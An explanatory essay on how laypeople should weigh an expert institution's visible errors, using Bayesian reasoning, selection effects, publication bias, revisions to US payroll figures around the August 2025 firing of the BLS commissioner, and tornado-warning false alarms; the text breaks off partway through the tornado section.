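# Trust in Expert Institutions After Visible Errors: How to Judge Whether the Errors Were Typical

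## How a record of errors bears on trust

People rely on expert institutions for statements they cannot check, such as a statistics agency's unemployment figure, a weather service's storm warning, or the settled view of a scientific field. Philosophers use the term deference for believing or acting on an expert's word without judging the evidence oneself. All such institutions make mistakes, and some of the mistakes become public. A layperson who hears of them has to decide how much to trust the institution's next statement. Trusting it exactly as before ignores evidence. Dismissing the institution entirely is often worse, because a source that is wrong one time in five is still right the other four, and because people who abandon one source usually turn to another that also makes mistakes.

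A visible error is a mistake that has become publicly known, and a track record is all of an institution's checkable statements, right and wrong. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the total number of statements of the same kind. Journalists seldom report that total, so readers usually can't tell from the news whether an error was typical.

Slate Star Codex's blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) shows how a writer can make a group look bad with true stories without giving the rate of wrongdoing. It opens with many news stories about cardiologists, including needless operations for money, sexual harassment, and a case of hiring a hitman to kill a rival. The author then admits to having picked cardiologists more or less at random, after one yelled at the author over a late-night call, and to knowing of no evidence that they behave worse than any other profession.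 The title's robbers are an example of the same method applied to a nation. If one in a thousand of a billion people is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true examples to choose from. The post also asks readers to judge how bad police brutality is from the stories they remember, first telling them that the United States has 100,000 police officers. It then changes the number to 500,000, which cuts the implied rate by four fifths although the stories are the same.

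Choosing a denominator means choosing a reference class, the set of statements one treats as comparable. If a statistics office issues 25 forecasts and 75 counts of past events, and gets five forecasts and no counts wrong, its error rate is 5% overall and 20% for forecasts. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the kind of statement one is judging. Someone deciding whether to believe a new forecast should use the 20%, and an office that cites the 5% instead is making its forecasts look more reliable by including easier statements. Critics can also distort the rate, by narrowing the class until it contains little besides the errors.

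An error rate should also be judged against how confident the institution said it was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a forecaster is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. If a forecasting office said it was 80% sure of each of its 25 forecasts, people should have expected about five misses, and anyone who took 80% as a guarantee was mistaken. If it had said it was 99% sure of each, and that confidence was justified, five or more misses would happen by chance fewer than five times in a million.

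### Two things called a base rate

People use "base rate" to mean two different things, and arguments about trust go wrong when they confuse the two. Sometimes it means the share of an institution's statements that are wrong, which is its error rate. Sometimes it means the share of institutions of that sort that are unreliable. This second share is usually called the prior, and it is the probability a layperson should start from before hearing about any particular errors. A person can get the error rate exactly right and still reach the wrong verdict by ignoring the prior.

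Psychologists have a name for the mistake, base-rate neglect, which Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes as giving the prior too little weight. The classic demonstrations date from the 1970s and 1980s, and later researchers have disputed how universal the failing is. Shavit connects it with a confusion among physicians, who mix up how often a test comes out positive in people with the disease and how likely the disease is in people with a positive test. The same mix-up is open to anyone judging an agency. How often an unreliable agency would produce a record like this one is one question. How likely it is that an agency with this record is unreliable is another, and the answer depends on how many agencies are unreliable to begin with. (Philosophers of science have had the same quarrel over what discarded theories imply about current ones.)

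### Five errors, different denominators

Under Bayes' rule, the odds, given the evidence, that an institution is unreliable equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the institution is unreliable than if it is reliable.

Suppose institutions come in just two kinds. A reliable one is wrong in 5% of its statements and an unreliable one in 20%. Before hearing of any errors, the layperson thinks it 80% probable that the institution is reliable, so the odds that it is unreliable start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Now somebody checks 25 of its statements, taking them as they come, and finds five wrong and twenty right. The likelihood ratio is

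(0.20 / 0.05)^5 × (0.80 / 0.95)^20 = 1,024 × 0.032 ≈ 33

Each error multiplies the odds that the institution is unreliable by 4, and each correct statement multiplies them by about 0.84. Together, the five errors and the correct statements raise the odds from 0.25 to about 8.2, so the probability that the institution is unreliable rises from 20% to 89%.

The same five errors give quite different results when the number of statements changes:

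| Statements checked | Likelihood ratio for "unreliable" | Probability that the institution is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 434 | 99% |
| 25 | 33 | 89% |
| 45 | about 1 | 21% |
| 100 | about 1/12,000 | 0.002% |

If the institution made 45 statements, the five errors hardly change the layperson's estimate of its reliability. If it made 100, they are overwhelming evidence that it is reliable, because a reliable institution would make about five errors in 100 statements and an unreliable one would almost certainly have made far more. Someone who knows only that there were five errors cannot tell which row of the table applies.

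The conclusion also depends on the prior. After five errors in 25, a person who began undecided should think the institution 97% likely to be unreliable. A person who began with good reason to think it 99% likely to be reliable should put that probability at only 25%. Both can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, so the useful argument between them is about where their priors came from.

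The layperson in the example initially thought the next statement was 8% likely to be wrong, an average of the 5% and 20% error rates weighted by the prior. After five errors in 25, the figure is 18%. That is more than double, and may well be reason to look for a better source, but the current source is still useful, and a replacement that is wrong 30% of the time would be worse.

This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the errors are independent. If a single faulty premise caused all five, they are closer to one error than to five, and one error against twenty separate correct statements gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.13. The probability that the institution is unreliable is then 3% instead of 89%. A tally cannot show whether the errors share a cause, so investigating why they happened may be more useful than compiling a longer list.

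Judging experts by their record of errors assumes that somebody knows which statements were wrong. Anyone can see whether a predicted storm arrived, but on many subjects, as Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts*, checking an expert's record tends to require the expertise that the layperson lacks. People are then tempted to count as an error whatever contradicts their present beliefs. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn distinguish this habit from judging a source by known outcomes, where ordinary statistics are enough. They simulated groups of 50 agents who received evidence that was right 66% of the time, exchanged views, and trusted a source more or less according to whether it agreed with them. At first these groups moved towards the truth faster than groups whose trust never changed. Later they fell behind because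 some groups had split into lasting camps, each treating contrary reports as a sign of a bad source, even though none of the agents had a motive to be biased.

### Errors that somebody went looking for

In the example the checker took statements as they came. Suppose instead that a critic reads through 1,000 of the institution's statements until five mistakes turn up, then publishes them. A reliable institution would have made about 50 mistakes in 1,000 statements and an unreliable one about 200, so the critic would almost certainly find five either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore practically 1, and the layperson should go on thinking the institution 80% likely to be reliable. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases one sees were not chosen at random.

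Hostile critics can be good sources on an institution's record if they report how many statements they read. Leaving out that number weakens their evidence, but hostility alone does not. Finding five errors takes about 100 statements on average with a reliable institution and about 25 with an unreliable one. If a critic reads in random order and reports that the fifth error came at the 25th statement, the likelihood ratio is 33 in favor of the institution being unreliable, exactly the same as for the neutral checker's evidence.

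Journalism is mostly a search of this kind, over a very large field. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on selection in news, argues that ten anecdotes about bad behaviour can teach us something about a village of 100 people but next to nothing about a "global village" of ten billion. Slate Star Codex cites a 2015 poll in which 58% of likely American voters said that there was a war on police, in a year that was on track to have fewer police officers shot dead than any since 1887 except 2013. The killings in the news were real, but two a week would be enough to fill it, and Slate Star Codex calculates that this is the number to expect if officers were murdered at the same rate as everybody else.

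Some errors are strong evidence that an institution is unreliable, even when a critic went looking for them. Five ordinary mistakes are worthless as evidence because reliable and unreliable institutions both make plenty, but rarer errors can be informative. Suppose a reliable institution fabricates a figure once in 100,000 statements and an unreliable one once in 1,000. A search through 1,000 statements will find at least one fabrication in about 1% of reliable institutions and 63% of unreliable ones. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 64 and raises the probability that the institution is unreliable from 20% to 94%. The essay on Littlewood's law therefore goes too far in concluding that one may at some point have to start ignoring anecdotes altogether. To judge whether a scandal matters, one can ask how likely a determined search would have been to find a similar one in a reliable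 institution of the same size.

### Successes that the institution chose to show

An institution can make itself look more reliable by choosing which of its statements to list. Suppose it has made 1,000 statements and publishes a list of 25 correct ones. A reader who mistakes the list for a fair sample will compute a likelihood ratio of about 73 in favour of reliability, and their confidence that the institution is reliable will rise from 80% to 99.7%. But even an unreliable institution would have about 800 correct statements to choose from, so the list is no evidence about its reliability.

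Outsiders rarely learn the total number of cases from which the visible ones come. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants American approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with journal articles on four newer antidepressants, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive were published as positive. Of the other 15, only seven were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment. The remaining eight were either unpublished or reported in articles that made a failed trial look like a success. For one of the drugs, vilazodone, the journals contained two trials, both positive, while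 the FDA had those two and five more, all negative.

For the older drugs the distortion was worse. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a review of that literature, the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of the 38. Turner and colleagues put the share of negative trials published as negative at 11%. Someone reading the journals would therefore think at least nine trials in ten had succeeded, when only about half had. If that share were 47%, the newer figure, the apparent success rate would still be at least 68%. In the complete files, the drugs did beat placebo on average. The difference for the newer group was 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 in the journals, so a reader of the journals was right that the drugs beat placebo but overestimated by how much.

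Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and found that 96% reported support. Among 71 papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results, the figure was 44%. Part of the difference may come from researchers saving their riskier ideas for papers accepted this way, but Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication, or fewer false positives, is a plausible reason for it. The 96% probably overstates how often psychologists' hypotheses are right, because it leaves out unpublished studies.

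### Whether people correct for what they did not see

A careful reader could allow for all this by asking what is missing and why. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether their average was above or below 100. A computerised information source then showed the participant more of the numbers, selected according to that guess. After a guess of "above", it showed all the remaining numbers over 100, adding low ones only if fewer than three high ones remained. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse. Participants then estimated the average, earning more the closer they came. Enke had explained the selection rule to everybody and required them to pass a test on it before starting.

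One can correct for the rule by counting each hidden number as the average of its possible values. After a guess of "above", those values are 50, 70 and 90, so each hidden number counts as 70. In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but including two 70s lowers the average to 110. The 38 people in the control group, whose screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, gave a mean answer of 109.8. The 74 who had to account for the missing numbers themselves gave a mean answer of 119.4.

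Enke scored answers from 0, for full correction, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers. Across the eight tasks, the group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. But in this group and two variants of it, only a few people consistently made a partial correction, and the typical answers of 60% of participants matched either the exact correction or no correction.

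Participants mostly had trouble noticing that the hidden numbers mattered. Nearly 80% could work out the average of the high or the low numbers when Enke asked them outright. People also averaged only the numbers they saw when the computer hid numbers at random, which left no bias to correct. Easier arithmetic cut the neglect score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. So did a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown, which lowered the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no visible difference.

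The setting is artificial, with no institution for anyone to like or resent, and the effect may not be the same size in the news. But I expect little comfort from that.

  

Enke's participants knew the rule by which the source chose what to show, but newspaper readers have to guess it. Other experiments had similar results. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player held information and decided whether to pass it to another. The holders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where players learned from others' results.

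### Why a clean record is the wrong standard

Visible errors are shocking partly because people expected none. Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?*, ran four studies with 3,278 people in all and found that American lay people credit scientists with considerably more objectivity and integrity than they credit to other highly educated people. Scientists themselves saw an even larger difference. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that such expectations leave room for political bias. In Hyde's account, partisans can present a retracted article as proof of corruption because much of the public does not know that a retraction may be an honest correction of an honest mistake. Hyde concedes that the account as a whole has little evidence so far.

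An institution that makes many statements should be expected to make some errors. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it has about a 28% chance of making 25 statements without an error and a 0.6% chance of making 100. Over 1,000 statements it will make about 50 mistakes, enough for a bad headline nearly every week for a year. An institution that makes many statements and has no known errors may be extraordinarily good, but it may also be saying only safe things or leaving its failures unpublished, as the makers of vilazodone did with five of seven trials.

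"Everyone makes mistakes" is no defence either. It is equally true of an institution that errs in 20% of its statements and one that errs in 5%, so its likelihood ratio is 1, the same as that of the critic's five errors. An institution that wants the excuse to count has to report how many comparable statements it made and how many were wrong. Even a low error rate doesn't show that it took care. *Trust and professionalism in science* makes negligence the test, so a layperson who trusts a scientist by default need only assume that the scientist has taken reasonable precautions against error, not that the scientist has avoided it. An agency that is wrong 5% of the time, but could have been wrong 2% of the time by running a check it skipped, has been negligent despite its good record.

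## Revisions to US jobs figures and the firing of August 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the US Department of Labor, usually announces on the first Friday of each month how many jobs American employers added or cut the month before. It then revises that number twice, on a published schedule, and keeps every version, which leaves a more complete record of its errors than most institutions leave. Anyone can look up every revision to a monthly figure since 1979 and see how many figures changed little.

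### How the Bureau makes the payroll figure

The jobs number comes from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, covering about 622,000 worksites. Each reports how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. Manning and Mance write in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that Bureau staff generally have 9 to 16 days to collect the answers before they start calculating, and that some firms have not finished their pay period by then. Just over 55% of participating businesses answer in time for the first estimate, about 91% by the second, and more than 93% by the third.

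Within each narrow industry, the Bureau takes the worksites that replied to its survey both this month and last, calculates their employment growth rate, and applies it to last month's total for the industry. New businesses cannot enter the sample for at least a year, and a business that has closed is hard to tell from one that didn't reply, so the Bureau adds a statistical model's forecast of the net jobs from openings and closings. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, finds that in recent years this forecast has made up well over half of the published gains in private jobs.

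Finally, the Bureau removes the usual seasonal swings, which are far larger than the changes people want to know about. In January 2025, the unadjusted number of jobs fell by 2,852,000, but the first published estimate, after seasonal adjustment, was a gain of 143,000.

The Bureau publishes a second estimate one month after the first, using late answers and recalculated seasonal factors, and a third a month after that. May's figure therefore appears in June, July and August. The Bureau does not revise it again until the annual benchmark, when it replaces its estimate of total employment in March with a nearly complete count from the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers must file. It spreads the difference back over the preceding eleven months in a straight line, adding eleven twelfths of it to February, ten twelfths to January, and so on. It publishes the result the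 following February. Because the difference is spread evenly, the benchmark adds little information about which months were good or bad, as Decker points out, and much of the survey's month-to-month noise stays in the record permanently.

### 1 August 2025

The report published that morning showed a gain of 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut the gain for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and the gain for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a total reduction of 258,000 jobs. The same day, President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom President Biden had appointed. On *Econ To Go*, a podcast from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, McEntarfer recalls opening an email from a reporter who wanted a comment on the president's post about her firing.

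Trump made two accusations that day, which *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. He said that the new figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad," and that McEntarfer had faked earlier figures to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. As proof of the second accusation, he cited overstatements of 818,000 jobs in March 2024 and 112,000 in August and September.

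Both numbers came from the Bureau's own announcements, and their dates weaken the accusation. The 818,000 was a preliminary benchmark revision published in August 2024, more than two months before the vote. The 112,000 was the combined cut to August and September in the report of 1 November 2024, four days before the vote. The same report gave a first estimate of only 12,000 new jobs for October, which an agency faking figures for Harris would be unlikely to have published. The claim about 2025 has a similar weakness, because the estimates that the Bureau cut had been making Trump's economy look better for weeks. Publishing high estimates and then cutting them would be a roundabout way to embarrass a president, although a sudden cut might make a worse headline than two weak months.

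Nobody has produced evidence of manipulation since. Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026) reports that Brett Matsumoto, the Bureau economist Trump chose to succeed McEntarfer, told senators in June 2026 that he had never believed the data were faked and that there could be technical reasons for the larger revisions. Trump had repeated the accusation of manipulation in January, and by then was also complaining of "VERY inaccurate numbers", according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). Anyone can use the Bureau's records to test the charge of inaccuracy, which is different from fraud.

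### Whether the revision was typical

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table of revisions, a month's first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs since 2003. The cuts of 125,000 and 133,000 were about two and a half times as large. That comparison slightly understates how unusual they were, because the 51,000 covers two rounds of revision and each cut happened in one. A single round changes the estimate by 33,000 or 34,000 on average, so each cut was nearly four times the usual size.

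Adding the two months together makes the event look much rarer. The combined cut of 258,000 is the largest in any report since 1979, when the Bureau's table begins, excluding the pandemic. The next largest, 199,000, was in December 2008, during the financial crisis. The Bureau made a larger upward revision in November 1983, when it raised two months by 285,000. Bloom and colleagues rank the 2025 revision only 28th by size among 482 reports since 1985. Summing the revisions in the Bureau's table puts it third, behind two reports from the pandemic years, so Bloom and colleagues may have combined the estimates differently.

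The revisions look less extreme when judged by how often large ones occur. In *How abnormal are the revisions in this month's jobs report?*, Helmstetter examined the first 300 months of the century, excluding the first six of the pandemic, and found 31 revisions of 100,000 or more, about one month in ten. Of these, 21 were increases and only ten were cuts, including the two reported in August 2025. Four of the other eight cuts fell between September 2008 and January 2009. A cut of that size can be expected every two or three years on average, and more often in a slump, but two in one report is unusual.

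The correction lowered the estimate of American payroll employment by 258,000 jobs, or 0.16% of a total of about 159 million. It also erased 89% of the growth previously reported for the two months, which fell from 291,000 new jobs to 33,000. The revision barely changed the estimate of how many Americans had jobs, but a central banker trying to tell whether hiring had stalled had been badly misinformed for weeks.

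Measuring revisions as a share of employment also changes the historical ranking. Between 1979 and 1982, when payrolls were only about 90 million, the Bureau made four two-month downward revisions of between 181,000 and 195,000. Each was about 0.2% of employment, a larger share than in 2025, so the August 2025 revision was not a record by that measure. But the comparison is a limited defence of the Bureau, which should do better now than it did then. Its survey covered about 160,000 establishments in those years, a quarter of today's number, and its sampling method was cruder.

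The choice of which revision to measure can also hide half of the event. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* (2026) tracks only the change from the first estimate to the second, and compares it with the average for 1990 to 2019. That is sensible for judging how far to trust a brand-new number. But the first revision to the May 2025 figure added 5,000 jobs, and the cut of 125,000 came a month later, so by this measure the initial May estimate looks very accurate.

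These comparisons show how large the errors are, but not whether they lean one way. The mean absolute revision, the 51,000 above, ignores plus and minus signs. The mean revision measures bias because it keeps the signs, so increases and cuts cancel out. Since 2003 the Bureau's mean revision has been +8,000, so its first estimates have been very slightly too low on average. If the Bureau had habitually inflated its first estimates and then quietly corrected them, the mean would be clearly negative.

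In 2025 the Bureau lowered its first estimate for every one of the ten months that have both a first and a third estimate, by 57,000 on average. The size of these revisions was close to normal, but it was unusual for all of them to be downward. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent, ten downward revisions in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. But revisions are not independent. From April 2021 to February 2022, with Biden in office, eleven first estimates in a row were too low. Runs like these suggest that many months' errors share a cause, and in the Bayesian example of the previous section, such errors counted for little more than a single error. The runs also fit poorly with political bias, since the low first estimates of 2021 made Biden's record look worse than it was.

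### Testing whether the Bureau has become less accurate

One bad report cannot show that an agency's error rate has changed. Benchmark revisions are better evidence because they compare the estimates with a near-complete count of jobs. The last three are usually given as −598,000 for March 2024, −898,000 for March 2025 and a preliminary −79,000 for March 2026 (for example, in Sheehan, *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, 2026). Only the 2025 figure is seasonally adjusted. Without the adjustment it is −862,000, or −0.5% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026).

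The −79,000 will probably change. The preliminary −818,000 that Trump quoted shrank to −598,000 in the final benchmark (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), and the next year's preliminary −911,000 shrank to −862,000. The −79,000 is also the net of larger errors that partly offset each other. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the private sector was 178,000 too high and government 99,000 too low. Still, a total error of about 0.1% is good, and American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) remarks that it came out without much notice. Someone who followed the Bureau only through the news would have heard much more about the two bad benchmarks than about the good one.

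The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's 2026 paper *BLS Benchmark Revisions* treats revisions between −0.5% and +0.5% of total employment as normal, a range that earlier researchers had inferred from the Bureau's own commentary. Most benchmark revisions since 1980 fall within it. The latest, for March 2025, was −0.54%, just outside the range, and the Cleveland economists do not consider it an obvious outlier. However, it was more than twice the average size of the revisions in the previous ten years, which was 0.2% regardless of sign.

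The Cleveland economists then tested for a structural break, a date after which a series behaves differently, in the revisions to monthly job growth from January 1980 to December 2025 (551 months). For each month they subtracted the third estimate from the latest one, which captures the effect of benchmarks and later seasonal adjustments. These revisions lowered a month's job growth by an average of only 4,512, but a quarter of them were below −59,000 and a quarter above +57,000.

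One test, by Bai and Perron, searches the whole series for breaks without needing a suspected date. It found none, even when the economists extended the series back to 1965. The other, the Chow test, checks whether the series differs before and after a suspected date. The economists tried January 2020 on the full first-to-latest revisions, and also mid-1978, when the Bureau changed its methods, and found no break at either date.

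The result is reassuring about the last few decades as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the last few years. Two bad years at the end of a 46-year series are too little data for such a test to detect a change reliably. The tests also looked for a shift in the average revision, counting upward revisions as positive and downward ones as negative, so they would have missed errors that grew equally in both directions.

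For each February release from 2010 to 2025, the economists also tested whether past benchmark revisions helped predict the newly benchmarked figures better than recent unemployment and payroll data alone. The revisions did help, which suggests the Bureau had not been learning everything it could from its past errors. When the calculation included revisions to months more than a year back, the relationship was significant at the 1% level in every year. With only the most recent year of revisions, it was weaker lately, and in some years it was significant only at the 10% level.

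Predictable errors are a more serious complaint than large ones, because someone could have corrected part of them. It is less clear how much, since a significance test shows that a pattern exists, not how much correcting for it would help. The pattern has also weakened over time. Still, recent downward benchmark revisions give readers a reason to adjust a new estimate down slightly.

### The critics' best case

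The fraud charge is a much weaker criticism of the Bureau than one based on the work of Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board who considers the survey highly accurate but still worries about it. The average size of the revision to private payrolls between the first and third estimates, whether up or down, rose from 0.028% of employment in 2015–2019 to 0.065% in 2020–2025. Decker excludes March and April 2020, so those extreme months don't explain the increase. Large upward revisions in 2021 and early 2022 explain some of it, but the average for 2025 alone was still 0.059%. In recent years, the revisions have also been persistently downward.

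The source of the errors has changed as well. From 2021 to 2024, about two thirds of the monthly revisions came from recalculated seasonal factors. In 2025 less than a tenth did, and most of the rest came from employers' late answers. The benchmark revision for March 2025 was the largest for private jobs since 2009. Decker attributes only 14% of that error to the model that forecasts business openings and closings, which critics often blame, compared with an average of 82% in the bad years of 2009, 2010 and 2012. The remainder comes mostly from the survey itself, either because businesses that don't answer are growing at a different rate from those that do, or because some report a different number to the survey than to the tax system. So even the third estimate, which includes nearly all the late answers, seems less accurate than it used to be.

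Falling participation is a plausible cause. The 93% response rate by the third estimate excludes businesses that refused to take part or stopped answering months ago. The share of the whole intended sample that responds has fallen a good deal since 2015, and so has the share that agrees to join. A smaller sample makes the estimates noisier. If the missing businesses differ from the others, the estimates are also biased, and collecting answers for longer does not help with businesses that never answer.

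However, the period Decker used, 2015 to 2019, was unusually calm. Revisions averaged 0.041% in 2010 to 2014 and 0.065% in 2007 to 2009, and the latter figure is the same as in the recent period. In twenty years the benchmark has rarely changed private employment by more than 0.5%, and never by 1%. Annual revisions to gross domestic product (GDP), the main measure of the economy's output, have averaged 0.7%, more than twice the 0.3% for payrolls, although GDP is much harder to measure. The unemployment rate has no benchmark because no complete count exists to check it against, so its lack of revisions doesn't show that it is more accurate.

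The evidence supports a modest loss of confidence in first estimates, especially in a weakening economy, and no loss of confidence in the Bureau's honesty. But that evidence comes from the Bureau's past record, and the Bureau has changed since. Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, writes that the Bureau lost many experienced staff in the layoffs and resignations of 2025, and that more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026. A government shutdown kept it from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. Still, the Bureau has continued to publish bad news. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto in August 2026, it released the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing, which suggests that fear of another firing was not shaping the numbers.

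### Whether a scheduled revision is an error

Manning and Mance call the revision process a strength rather than a deficiency. They have a point, though they also have an obvious interest in saying so. The Bureau could eliminate most visible revisions by waiting two months and publishing only the third estimate. The public would then never have seen the first estimates of 139,000 jobs for May and 147,000 for June, but it would have had no figure for May until August. The Bureau could also publish the first estimate and never revise it, which would make the data less accurate. Punishing an agency for revising encourages it to do one or the other.

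Calling an estimate an error usually implies that somebody should have got it right. A first estimate made when only 55% of participating businesses have answered is a forecast of the result once all the answers are in, and professional users know it will change. It is a mistake only if the Bureau could have done better with the information it had, or claimed more certainty than was justified. The Cleveland result on predictable revisions counts somewhat against the Bureau on the first test. The Bureau has since improved its model of business openings and closings, which from February 2026 has used each month's survey answers as well as past records.

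The schedule excuses the fact that revisions happen, but not their size or direction, so "we always revise" is an inadequate defence. Each revision measures the difference between an early estimate and a better one, so revisions can be used to compute an error rate. They understate the total error, though, because the third estimate is also imperfect and the benchmark may change it again.

Readers can use the typical size of revisions to interpret a jobs estimate without deciding what to call the errors. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Bureau announced a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revised the previous two months down by 78,000. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) points out that the average revision between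 the first and third estimates in 2025 was 53,000, so the loss could easily become a gain, and advises looking at the trend instead. Job growth was slowing in both the Bureau's figures for private employers and those of the payroll company ADP.

### What the loss of trust cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of the firing. They started from an index of economic policy uncertainty, which counts newspaper articles that use terms related to that subject. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week beginning 1 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or 50%.

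They tried to separate the effect of the firing from that of other events that week. Using 40 years of earlier jobs reports, they estimated how much the index normally moves after a revision of a given size, and subtracting this left a rise of 118.4 points. Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, had also resigned on 1 August. To allow for her resignation and other news, they counted articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty" and found that 47 of 253 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau. They therefore attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the firing.

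They converted points into dollars using an older estimate that a 90-point rise lasting a month lowers industrial production by 1.1%. They scaled this down to 22 points and a single week, then applied it to an economy of $31.1 trillion to get a loss of $19.3 billion. The Bureau's yearly budget was $704 million, which gives their headline figure of about $25 for every $1 spent on the agency.

The calculation is easy to follow, but its result depends on the assumptions. Dividing the rise between McEntarfer and Kugler alone, by the number of articles naming each, would have given a loss of $73 billion, and using the whole 118.4 points would have given $104 billion. All three figures rest on one event with no comparison group. The index measures newspaper coverage, and newspapers would cover a president firing a statistician whether or not any company changed its plans. The older estimate is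 for industrial production, which usually swings more than the rest of the economy, so applying it to all of GDP probably overstates the loss. Assuming that the effect lasted just one week probably understates it, since Bloom and colleagues give reasons to think that the doubts would persist.

The ratio of 25 to 1 is the cost of one shock divided by a year's budget. It does not mean that another dollar for the Bureau would bring in $25. Groshen, one of the four economists, ran the Bureau from 2013 to 2017, which is a reason to check the assumptions with some care, though they are all laid out in the paper.

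The revision was very large, but it accounted for an estimated 8.4 points of the 126.8-point rise in the uncertainty index that week, about 7%. The estimate is based on how the index moved after ordinary revisions, and the two were only loosely related, so it may not hold for a revision this large.

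## False alarms in tornado warnings

A false alarm is a tornado warning with no tornado, and a miss is a tornado with no warning. The US National Weather Service, which issues the country's tornado warnings, could avoid most false alarms by warning less often, but it would then miss more tornadoes. At a given level of skill, forecasters can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the number of false alarms is a poor guide to how good they are.

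### How often the warnings are wrong

Local forecast offices issue a tornado warning when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025). Each warning covers a set area and time. If no tornado touches down there in that time, the warning counts as a false alarm, even if one touches down a mile outside the area. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. It leaves out all the storms for which forecasters correctly issued no warning, so the share of all their decisions that were wrong is much lower.

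In a presentation to emergency managers, Graham (2026) reports 3,014 tornado warnings for 2025. The Service's goal is a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. At exactly 71%, that many warnings would include about 2,140 false alarms.

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) assessed the warnings for the inspector general of the Commerce Department, to which the Service belongs. The Service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022. It has not met its other two goals since 2011. One is a detection rate of at least 72%, meaning the share of a tornado's time on the ground that a warning covers, averaged over all tornadoes. *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024), a data set from NOAA, the Service's parent agency, includes yearly detection rates between 57% and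 64%.

The other goal is a lead time of at least 13 minutes. The Service tells the public that lead time is the gap between the warning and the tornado, but since fiscal 2008 it has calculated it as the average notice for each minute the tornado was on the ground, counting zero for minutes that no warning covered. In December 2022 a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area was on the ground for seven minutes before the warning came and nine minutes after it. Its lead time was zero by the public definition and 2.65 minutes by the official calculation. There is some reason for the official method, since people further along the path did get some notice, but it gives results 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher than the public definition would. That implies an average lead time of roughly eight minutes by the official method and seven by the public definition.

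These averages mostly describe weak tornadoes. The Service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year from 2008 to 2022, but only 44 a year reached category 3 or higher on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and estimates wind speed from damage. For these stronger tornadoes, the Service has met its lead-time goal since 2008. The same records can therefore support both a critic's claim that warnings come too late and a defender's claim that they come in time for the worst tornadoes.

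### The probability at which a warning pays

Suppose sheltering costs C and prevents a loss of L if a tornado comes. If the probability of a tornado is p, sheltering saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If sheltering costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. A forecaster who follows this rule will warn about a storm with a 10% chance of a tornado, knowing that nine in ten such warnings will be false.

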